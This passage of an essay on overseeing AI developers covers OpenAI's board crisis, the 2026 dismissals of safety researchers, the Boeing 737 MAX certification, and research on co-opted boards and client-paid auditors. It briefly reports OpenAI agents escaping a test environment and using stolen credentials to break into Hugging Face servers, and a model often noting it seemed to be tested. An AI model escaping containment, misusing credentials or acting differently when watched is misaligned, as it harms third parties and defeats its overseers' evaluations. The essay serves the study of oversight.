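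Some of the four cases are more serious than others. Boards seldom approve individual products, so the silence about ChatGPT might have been an ordinary misjudgment of what directors would want to know. It looks worse at a company whose board existed to make sure that AI was safe. Microsoft ran the India test, but it matters here because the directors were relying on a safety check that a partner could skip without their knowledge. The fund bears on α, because a chief executive's private interests are among the first things an overseer needs to know when deciding how far to trust him. Altman may have gained nothing from the fund, as he said, but the directors could not assess an arrangement they didn't know about.

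The claim about the three approvals is the most damaging, if Hagey's account is right. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed overseer knows it is uninformed, but a board that believes a committee has reviewed something sees no need to look further, so a false assurance does more harm than silence. Someone could easily have checked the claim by asking for the committee's records. The public accounts don't establish whether Altman misled the directors deliberately or was mistaken, and Hagey relied on insiders, some of whom may have had reasons to make him look bad.

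Toner's explanation for why the board waited so long fits the model well. Each time a concern arose, she said, Altman had an innocuous explanation for it. One innocuous explanation gives a director little reason to stop trusting a chief executive. But after years of them, she said, all four directors who voted to dismiss him had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". In the model's terms, their estimate of α had fallen so far that approving his proposals unseen no longer made sense. They had few other sources of information, so they couldn't easily go back to checking his proposals one by one.

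She says the last straw also concerned information. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. She says Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. A chief executive who deals with directors separately can give them different versions of events, and they will find out only if they talk to each other.

### Insiders who speak up

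An overseer that can't rely on the chief executive can turn to the people who work for him. OpenAI's directors got much of their information about Altman's management from two employees, Murati and Sutskever. Murati told board members she had doubts about his leadership, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that she, Sutskever and Toner began documenting his actions.

Sutskever worked at the company full time, yet even he relied on Murati for much of his memo. When a lawyer asked who had told him that Altman set Murati against Daniela Amodei, a former colleague who went on to co-found Anthropic, he said Murati had. A part-time director sees less of the company and could hardly do without such an informant.

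Insiders report grievances as well as facts. In testimony that Zvi reproduces, Sutskever also recalled faulting Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demands of Dario Amodei, another future founder of Anthropic. Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever's complaint was about indecision and has little to do with whether Altman told the truth. An overseer has to separate complaints like this from complaints about honesty, and to allow for what the informant might gain.

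In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a willing insider raises E with little work by the overseer, but the insider takes the risk. Management can therefore weaken a veto, intentionally or not, by making it risky for insiders to talk, even if the overseer's legal powers stay the same. Hetzner reports that OpenAI's exit agreements contained a nondisparagement clause under which former employees who criticized the company could lose their vested equity. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up his equity to avoid being bound by the clause. When it became public in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. The clause could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, said he had signed solely to avoid losing his equity.

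### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. At the start of October it dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager.

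The three then wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the nonprofit board committee that can require safety changes and halt model releases, and to two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that safety staff see risks first and rely on outside experts to work out how to address them, and that the freedom to work with those experts without fear "is itself an essential safety mechanism". They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor what its most advanced models are doing, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

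Each of them also described the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it had dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she opened the email by accident.

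OpenAI denies that it punished the three researchers for their views. It said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

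Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has published no specifics and METR declined to comment. The three have an obvious interest in having their version believed, while a company may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. It also has to be able to enforce confidentiality, particularly on people who handle security incidents.

The effect of Balesni's dismissal on oversight depends less on the true reason for it than on what the remaining staff believe. He had been working on agreements between companies to keep advanced models monitorable, and according to the letter, this work was coordinated with board members and senior executives. If that is accurate, his colleagues may conclude that a board member's support offers little protection. If OpenAI is right about the violations, they may still not know which conduct broke the rules, and will probably be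 more cautious with everyone, including the board.

The Safety and Security Committee is better placed than the public to settle the matter, because as a board committee it can presumably ask for the investigation's evidence and question all three former employees. If it relies on management's summary instead, it will be in much the same position as the directors who heard that three enhancements had passed a safety review.

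## When overseers lack the expertise to judge

Even if the Safety and Security Committee obtains every document it asks for, its members might be unable to tell whether a safety claim in those documents is sound. That is a failure at the second of the five stages. More disclosure lets overseers who lack only information reach a decision, but it doesn't help those who lack the expertise to evaluate what they read.

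### How judgment passes to management's specialists

Imagine a board that will release an AI model only if the model wouldn't help an amateur make a biological weapon. The directors can't test this themselves, so management's specialists do it for them.

1. They choose a test, say 200 questions about laboratory work.
2. They set a threshold, and decide that any score below 80% is safe.
3. They interpret the result. The model scores 74%, and they judge that it was doing its best and that the questions resemble the problems an amateur would face.
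4. They write a two-page summary, which reports that the model is below the threshold.

The directors can confirm that the test result of 74% is below the 80% threshold and that the right people signed. They can't tell whether the threshold was sensible or whether the test measured anything relevant. Nobody has lied to them, and they can still refuse approval, but management's staff made every choice that led to the result.

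Directors who lack expertise also have some reason to distrust their own doubts. Suppose 10 of every 100 safety claims are unsound. An expert reviewer objects to nine of the unsound claims and nine of the 90 sound ones, so half of the expert's objections are right. A reviewer with little expertise objects to three of the unsound claims and 18 of the sound ones, so six out of seven of that reviewer's objections are mistaken. When management answers one of these objections with a confident explanation, the reviewer is usually correct to give way. Holding firm makes sense only if a release based on an unsound claim does more than six times as much harm as blocking one based on a sound claim.

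### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

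The FAA can veto an airliner's design by refusing to certify it. Like most aviation authorities, it delegates some of the checking to manufacturers' employees, because they know the product best. It has done so for more than 50 years. Under a program that began in 2005, Boeing itself appointed and managed the employees who did this checking. There were about 1,500 of them, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, six of whom were senior.

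The program was meant for well-understood or low-risk designs, so that the FAA could concentrate on whatever was new or critical to safety. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA at first reserved the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version of one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but also let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the plane two months later.

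#### What the FAA's engineers did not grasp

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. The software moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail that tilts the nose up or down. It originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor, although the plane had two.

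The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the expanded MCAS software. Boeing was certifying the MAX as a revision of an older 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several revised documents. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, which came too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

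Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but they worked in separate groups and none had complete information about it. The certification produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the plane, and none was specifically about MCAS. The panel thought engineers who understood the software would probably have demanded one. Such a paper would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

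Part of the problem was a lack of information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing never told the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to. In 2013 Boeing employees also agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because emphasizing that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A designee who was supposed to represent the FAA approved the plan. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and called it new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that it sometimes did.

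Even full disclosure might not have enabled the FAA to judge the safety of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some of the FAA's engineers had limited experience and knowledge of key technical aspects of the project. After the first crash, a draft FAA review concluded that an independent reviewer could not have effectively evaluated the safety assessment or learned from it how MCAS affected other systems.

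Delegation may also erode the expertise needed to supervise the delegated work, because engineers who hand over difficult analyses lose practice in doing them. The panel suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved.

The regulator had reason to rely on Boeing. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, and the panel said that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. But that record came from familiar designs, so it was weak evidence about the safety of new software that could move the stabilizer without a pilot's command.

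#### What the inquiries changed

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which nevertheless led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. This finding undermines oversight that mainly checks whether people followed the procedure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review likewise warned that, as aircraft grow more complex, complying with every rule doesn't necessarily make them safe.

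The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that the agency published a plan in May 2020 to address an earlier review of its certification process. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say over who becomes a designee, and restricted the delegation of novel features. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Two are still listed as open, including one to update the rule for certifying new versions of old aircraft.

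The FAA was not fully independent even when it ran its own tests. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A later audit found continuing weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, a statement by Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. Because that audit concerned production, it offers little evidence about whether the FAA now judges designs better.

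### Experts with interests of their own

The designees with the expertise to check Boeing's work on the MAX were Boeing employees. In December 2015 one of them asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which later occurred in both crashes. They largely dismissed the question, and it never reached the FAA. Six months later an adviser to the designees asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded reported "undue pressure".

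Boards face a similar problem when they recruit experts. Güner, Malmendier and Tate studied bankers on the boards of American companies in *Financial Expertise of Directors* (2008). When commercial bankers joined a board, the company raised more outside funding and its investment depended less on the cash it had available. But the extra funding went mostly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities, which are safe customers for a bank but have little use for a loan, rather than to companies that lacked the money for promising projects. Companies with investment bankers on their boards made larger bond issues and worse acquisitions, and both kinds of deal earn fees for investment banks.

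Companies that already plan to borrow may invite bankers onto their boards, so the pattern doesn't prove that the bankers caused the borrowing. But good advice alone doesn't easily explain why the extra money went where it was least useful.

Expert directors can improve oversight when they have no such conflict. In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005), Agrawal and Chadha compared 159 American companies that had to correct their published earnings with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. The independence of the board and its audit committee made no detectable difference, but companies were less likely to need a correction if either had an independent director with financial expertise. This too is a correlation, since well-run companies may simply attract such directors. Accounting also has settled standards that an expert can apply, which AI safety mostly lacks.

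### Judging whether an AI model is safe to release

Reviewers of AI models often have little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some recent models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for routine tests, but less so for finding dangers nobody has thought to test for.

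METR spent three weeks testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in spring 2025, and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal further capabilities or risks. It got better access to GPT-5 that August, including the model's written reasoning and answers to questions about its training. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the catastrophic risks METR had examined, but its argument relied partly on OpenAI's assurances, which it could not check. Only the developer has a model's training records and unreleased versions, so outsiders can't reproduce many of the developer's results.

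Sometimes even specialists can't draw a conclusion, and a director with no technical background can hardly do better. Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behavior was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

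Developers also rely on their own experts' opinions when tests can't settle a question. One of Anthropic's thresholds for stronger safeguards was whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. To help rule this out for Opus 4.6, the company surveyed 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could. They were probably among the people best informed on the question, but they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

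Overseers looking for independent experts have few to choose from, and many of those have ties to the developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, the first head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at its British counterpart, who also worked at Google DeepMind. There seems to be no reliable count of such ties across the whole field. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined AI faculty at four leading universities and found that most of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The study is a few years old and covers AI researchers generally, but safety specialists are probably not much more independent of the industry.

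Former employees can be strict reviewers. Those who have trained large models know where the problems tend to be, and some left because they were worried about safety. A bigger problem than leniency may be that people who learned the same methods at the same few companies tend to overlook the same things.

### What might help

The most direct remedy is to give the overseer technical staff who don't report to management. They could choose some of the tests, set thresholds before the results arrive and read the underlying data, instead of leaving all of this to management's specialists. They would also need regular practical work to keep up their skills.

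Technical staff are of little use to an overseer, however, if its leaders ignore them. FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. An overseer could require anyone who rejects its technical staff's advice to give written reasons. The law generally protects directors who rely on experts in good faith, and it doesn't usually require them to choose their own experts.

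A second expert opinion is cheaper than a permanent staff. If two reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of the flaws will get past both. If they use the same tests and share the same assumptions, that share could be close to 20%. An overseer gains more from a second reviewer who has a different background or starts from the raw data than from another specialist who reads the same summary. Competitors can also provide expert review. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, so experts outside each developer's control examined its models. But the models were already public, and rivals have reasons to be harsh, or to be gentle if they expect the same treatment in return.

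Putting the burden of proof on management is of limited help to an overseer who can't judge the proof. Aviation law already required Boeing to show that the MAX complied, but the FAA still had to decide whether Boeing had done so, and it had too few people who could tell.

The burden of proof helps more if the overseer treats an explanation it can't follow as a failure to meet that burden. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly urged the FAA to refuse system descriptions scattered across several documents. A board without technical knowledge could apply that rule and also require management to state in advance which results would stop a release. The rule would block some safe products whose makers explained them badly, and a clear, well-organized argument could still be wrong. As with missing information, refusing is worth the loss of some safe products mainly when a mistake could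 be catastrophic.

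## Overseers chosen and removed by those they oversee

An overseer who has the facts and can judge them must still be willing to object, the third of the five stages. That willingness depends partly on who appoints the overseer and who can remove them. Coles, Daniel and Naveen note in *Co-opted Boards* (2014) that stockholders still almost always elect the company's candidates, and that the chief executive at least approves the list.

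### How success buys a friendlier board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, try to explain how directors can still monitor a chief executive who helped choose them. In their model, the sitting directors and the chief executive bargain, often implicitly, over who will fill vacancies, and the result determines how independent the board is. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how good he looks compared with his possible replacements.

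Adams and colleagues, two of whom built the model, describe how a round of it works.

1. The company has a period of results, and the directors revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability.
2. They either dismiss him or bargain with him over his pay and the make-up of the board.
3. The resulting board decides whether to look into his ability more closely, which costs it effort.
4. If it finds that he is worse than a likely replacement, it dismisses him.

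A hypothetical example shows why directors make concessions to a chief executive. Suppose a strong chief executive earns the company $130 million, a weak one earns $80 million, and an untried replacement earns $100 million on average. After a good year, the directors think there is a 60% chance that theirs is strong, so they expect him to earn $110 million. Because that is more than they expect from a replacement, he can ask for something in return for staying. After a bad year, they might put the chance at 20%, expect only $90 million, and dismiss him.

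Even after the good year, there is a 40% chance that he is weak. If he is, discovering it and replacing him would gain the company $20 million, so knowing for certain is worth $8 million on average. But investigating a chief executive takes time and causes friction, and both rise steeply as the directors become more thorough.

| Chance that the board learns the truth | Average gain from replacing a weak chief executive | Cost of the effort | Net gain to the board | His risk of dismissal |
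|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $6.4m | $3.2m | $3.2m | 32% |
| 70% | $5.6m | $2.45m | $3.15m | 28% |
| 60% | $4.8m | $1.8m | $3.0m | 24% |
| 50% | $4.0m | $1.25m | $2.75m | 20% |

Left to itself, the board would choose 80%. If keeping his job is worth $5 million to the chief executive, each 10-point reduction is worth as much to him as a $200,000 raise. The reduction to 70% costs the board $50,000 and the next, to 60%, costs another $150,000, so both are cheaper than the raise. Going to 50% would cost another $250,000, so the board stops at 60% and gives him anything further as salary.

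The directors let the chief executive influence the next few appointments instead of writing 60% into a contract. The new directors are less inclined to investigate him, so a weak chief executive's chance of escaping discovery doubles from 20% to 40%.

In general, a board starts with the degree of independence it likes best, so giving up a little leaves it only slightly worse off, while every dollar of salary costs a full dollar. Stockholders may see the trade of independence for a lower salary differently. If the effort saved is the directors' own, the stockholders in this example lose $1.6 million of expected profit to avoid a $400,000 raise.

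### Independent directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied appointments at large American companies in the mid-1990s. Companies that had the chief executive on the nominating committee, or had no such committee, appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones, meaning outsiders with conflicts of interest. When these companies appointed an independent director, the share price reacted less favorably than at other companies. Investors apparently thought an independent director was worth less if the chief executive had helped choose that director. The study doesn't establish that the chief executive's involvement caused the weaker appointments, since a chief executive may get onto the committee because the board is already weak.

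Coles and colleagues used a simpler measure, counting directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. At about 1,500 American companies from 1996 to 2010, the co-opted share of the board averaged 47%.

A board normally becomes more likely to dismiss its chief executive when the company's shares do worse than the market. This link was almost two-thirds weaker when the co-opted share of the board was 79% instead of 47%, a difference of one standard deviation. Chief executives were also paid about 7% more at the higher share, or roughly $345,000 a year. Their pay did not depend more on performance, so the extra money was probably not compensation for more risk. Companies with the higher share also invested slightly more, which could have been good or bad for shareholders.

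On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but about half of those had joined under the current chief executive. Discipline tended to be weaker on boards with a larger share of these co-opted independents, and stronger on boards with a larger share of independents who had joined before the chief executive took over. This may explain why researchers who count independent directors so often find no clear effect.

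The usual tests of independence cover jobs, payments and family ties, but not who proposed the director, whether he hopes for another term, or whether he shares the chief executive's views. A retired executive who has always believed that boards should leave management alone can pass every test. If the chief executive chose him for that belief, he may defer without feeling any gratitude or fear.

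The measure is crude, because some directors who join after the chief executive are tough and some who were there first are old friends of the chief executive. Coles and colleagues also counted any chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed, which must include some who left for better jobs. But they checked two other explanations, that long-serving chief executives are powerful for other reasons and that new directors are merely inexperienced, and neither accounted for the results.

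### Whether good executives earn friendly boards

A harder objection follows from Hermalin and Weisbach's own model. If chief executives win friendly boards by succeeding, then friendly boards will tend to have able chief executives, and may be right to forgive them a bad year. A friendly board can even be useful. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a strong board can use the threat of dismissal to take back a chief executive's rewards after he has done the work. Expecting this, he makes less effort, so the company may do better with a weaker board.

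To separate cause from correlation, researchers have used the rules that followed the scandals at Enron and other companies. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq proposed them in 2002, and regulators approved them in 2003. The rules required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to allow only independent directors on the committees for nominations, pay and audit.

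In *Board Structure and Monitoring*, Guo and Masulis (2013) followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 and compared those that had to make their boards or nominating committees more independent with similar companies that already met the requirements. In 2001, about 25% of the companies lacked an independent majority on the board, and 69% lacked a fully independent nominating committee. Guo and Masulis measured discipline by how much a chief executive's chance of being forced out rose when the company's performance fell from 23% above the market to 20% below it.

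Before the rules, such a fall raised the yearly chance of dismissal by only 1.5 percentage points at companies without an independent majority. Afterward, the increase grew by 2.4 points more at those companies than in the comparison group. The nominating committee rule had an effect of about 2 points and mattered even where the board already had an independent majority. Its effect was larger at companies where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Independent audit and pay committees made no clear difference, which suggests that the results don't just reflect a tougher mood after the scandals.

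*Board Structure and Monitoring* (2012), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that share prices and operating results improved after forced departures at companies that had to adopt a majority of independent directors. These boards were therefore probably dismissing the right people, as well as dismissing more often.

Coles and colleagues used the same rules and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Companies without an independent majority mostly complied by adding new directors, who all counted as co-opted because they joined under the current chief executive. Among these companies, more co-option still went with higher pay and weaker discipline for the chief executive, although the evidence on dismissals was marginally significant.

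The two findings are compatible. Guo and Masulis measured the overall effect of the rules, which made boards stricter on average. Coles and colleagues estimated the effect of co-option within that change. Replacing insiders with outsiders can make a company's board stricter, but the company can still lose part of the benefit if the chief executive has a say in choosing the outsiders.

*How Sarbanes-Oxley Affects Board Changes and CEO Turnover* (2017) reports that 26.4% of the companies that already complied with the rules on board independence reduced their number of independent directors, apparently treating the legal minimum as a target. At least one study of the period found that boards dominated by independent directors became less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. Guo and Masulis found that forced departures became rarer overall in those years, perhaps because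 boards were cautious during the financial crisis, so such results depend heavily on the choice of comparison group.

*CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) tested the bargaining model directly, using records of American boards from 1918 to 2011 that covered more than 16,000 chief executives. As the model predicts, boards became more independent when a new chief executive arrived and less so as he stayed, especially if the company did well. But the decline was only about 0.14 percentage points a year. At that rate, a board of ten would take some 70 years to lose one independent director. After 2002 the decline disappeared, while long-serving chief executives became more likely to chair the board as well. Management may have shifted its influence to the chairmanship because the new rules didn't restrict it.

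The small effect that Graham and colleagues found does not refute the theory, because they counted how many directors were formally independent, and a chief executive can gain influence without changing that number. In the data of Coles and colleagues, formal independence stayed near 69% however long the chief executive had served, while the co-opted share kept rising as chief executives replaced independent directors with other independent directors.

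Graham and colleagues also studied how share prices moved when a chief executive died in office. Returns were about 3% higher when the executive had been powerful, meaning a founder, the board's chair or someone who had served for a long time. If power were only a reward for ability, investors should have been sorrier to lose these executives. Few chief executives die in office, so the result needs some caution, but it fits the idea that a chief executive can keep a friendly board after the success that earned it has ended.

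### OpenAI's empty seats and the attempt to remove Toner

At the start of 2023 OpenAI's board had nine members, six of them from outside the company. Three of those six left that year, the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. The New York Times reported in November that the remaining three employees and three independent directors could not agree on who should fill the empty seats. The even split probably made agreement harder, since the first new director could decide any vote that divided insiders from outsiders.

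The departures also ended Altman's friendly majority on the board, which Sutskever had seen as an obstacle to dismissing him. A chief executive who relies on such a majority has to replace directors who leave, and the deadlock stopped Altman from doing so.

Altman became chief executive in 2019. Of the six remaining directors, only Toner had joined since then, so the co-opted share was 17%. This low share fits the finding that directors who joined before the chief executive are more willing to dismiss him. But Toner was also one of Altman's sharpest critics, so a joining date is a poor guide to how an individual director will act.

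Toner's October 2023 paper on how governments and companies signal their intentions suggested that the release of ChatGPT had spurred other companies to cut corners, and it presented Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot as more careful. According to the New York Times, Altman told colleagues by email that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

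Altman's complaint had some merit. Most companies expect directors to raise their criticisms in the boardroom, and a regulator might well quote a director's published doubts. But this board existed to put safety ahead of the business, and a director who can't discuss safety in public has one less way to press for it.

Toner's charge that Altman lied to other directors to get her removed is more serious. The New Yorker reported in December 2023 that he had approached them individually, and that some compared notes and concluded he had misrepresented their views to each other. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told the magazine that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board. In March 2024 Altman wrote that he should have handled the matter "with more grace and care".

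Removing Toner would have required four of the six votes and left three employees and two outsiders on the board. D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever could still have removed Altman by outvoting him and Brockman three to two. But the employees would have had a majority in votes to fill the empty seats, which would have given them a strong influence over the board's future.

Altman had much more influence over the board after it dismissed him than before, and he reportedly helped to vet its new members. For Hermalin and Weisbach, bargaining power comes from looking hard to replace, and the staff's threat to follow Altman to Microsoft made him look almost irreplaceable. According to news reports, Murati, Kwon and Lightcap were pushing for a new board, as were investors, who had drawn up a list of possible directors that included Bret Taylor.

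By March 2024 the board had seven members, and only Altman and D'Angelo had been on it when Altman first became chief executive. The co-opted share, meaning directors who joined after that point, had risen from 17% to 71%. The new directors were not necessarily pliable. Taylor and Summers had long careers that owed nothing to Altman, and the old board had won a seat for D'Angelo in the same negotiation. But most members had joined on terms Altman had accepted, after seeing what happened to their predecessors.

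### Why removal matters as much as appointment

American presidents appoint federal judges, but the judges serve for life and often rule against the president who appointed them. A director chosen by an impartial committee might still be less independent than those judges if management can remove him the next year. The same is true of an auditor whom the client can replace.

Guo and Masulis give two reasons why an independent nominating committee might make directors stricter. The chief executive can no longer pick sympathetic people, and directors worry less that they won't be renominated if they annoy him. Their results don't show how much each reason contributes. Vincent Warther's model, which Adams and colleagues summarize, focuses on the second reason. A director who reveals doubts about the chief executive may lose his seat if he turns out to be in the minority, so several directors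 with the same doubts may all keep quiet.

Fixed terms protect an overseer from sudden dismissal. Staggered terms also slow down anyone who wants to take over the board. If five members serve five-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a chief executive who controlled every appointment would need three years to get a majority. This only delays a takeover, because half of the chief executives in the sample of Coles and colleagues had been in office for six years or more.

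A fixed term also does little to protect the independence of an overseer who wants to be reappointed, particularly as the term runs out. A single long term solves that problem, but the organization then loses overseers just as they have come to understand it, and some may start looking for their next job. Long terms can protect management too, because stockholders who want a stricter board can't quickly replace a passive one.

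A rule that allows dismissal only for cause, such as misconduct or incapacity, stops management from removing an overseer just for voting no. Under such a rule, Altman would have had to show that Toner's publishing the paper was misconduct, whereas he only needed to find four directors who wanted her gone. But if the overseer's colleagues decide what counts as cause, and most of them side with management, they may call public criticism a breach of loyalty. The rule also protects lazy or incompetent overseers, so it works best when they serve fixed terms.

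A self-renewing board chooses its own new members, as many charities' boards and Anthropic's trustees do and OpenAI's board did. This keeps investors from voting in their own candidates, and it keeps managers out of the selection if none sit on the board. Three managers sat on OpenAI's board, so half of the people choosing new overseers worked for the company. Self-renewal also tends to preserve whatever majority exists. A careful board can keep choosing careful successors for decades, but once a majority defers to management, it will probably choose others who do the same, and no outsider has the power to correct it.

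An evenly divided board may fail to fill an empty seat. One remedy is to let an outside body fill any seat that stays empty for, say, 90 days. Neither side could then gain by stalling, though management would have a new reason to court the outside body.

All these rules limit formal removal, but the three directors who left OpenAI's board in November 2023 gave up their seats in a negotiation. Rules about terms of office or cause for removal would not have stopped them from resigning.

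## Outside reviewers who depend on the client for pay and access

Management can usually replace an outside reviewer when the contract ends, even though it can't outvote one. The client also normally chooses the reviewer, pays the fee, and decides which records and systems the reviewer sees. Reviewers who want to keep a client can soften a verdict without lying. They can agree to leave the worst risk out of the review, accept an explanation they would have questioned elsewhere, or approve, with recommendations, something they should have refused.

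Suppose a reviewer makes a profit of $300,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years, for a total of $1.5 million. This year the client's product should fail the review. If the reviewer refuses approval, there is a 60% chance that the client will leave, so refusing costs $900,000 on average. If the reviewer approves the product, there is a 5% chance that someone will discover the false approval, which would cost the reviewer $10 million in fines and lost business. Approving therefore costs $500,000 on average, which is $400,000 less than refusing.

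The reviewer would do better to refuse if the chance of discovery were above 9%, or if the chance of losing the client were below about 33%. The calculation doesn't include harm to the public, so a false approval that might cost other people a billion dollars is as tempting as one that might cost them a million, as long as the reviewer's penalty is the same.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

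The best evidence that these incentives matter, and that changing them works, comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run there with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But the plants chose and paid them, and hardly anyone checked their work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for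 an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly picked about half for a reformed audit.

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
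| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiable, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees |

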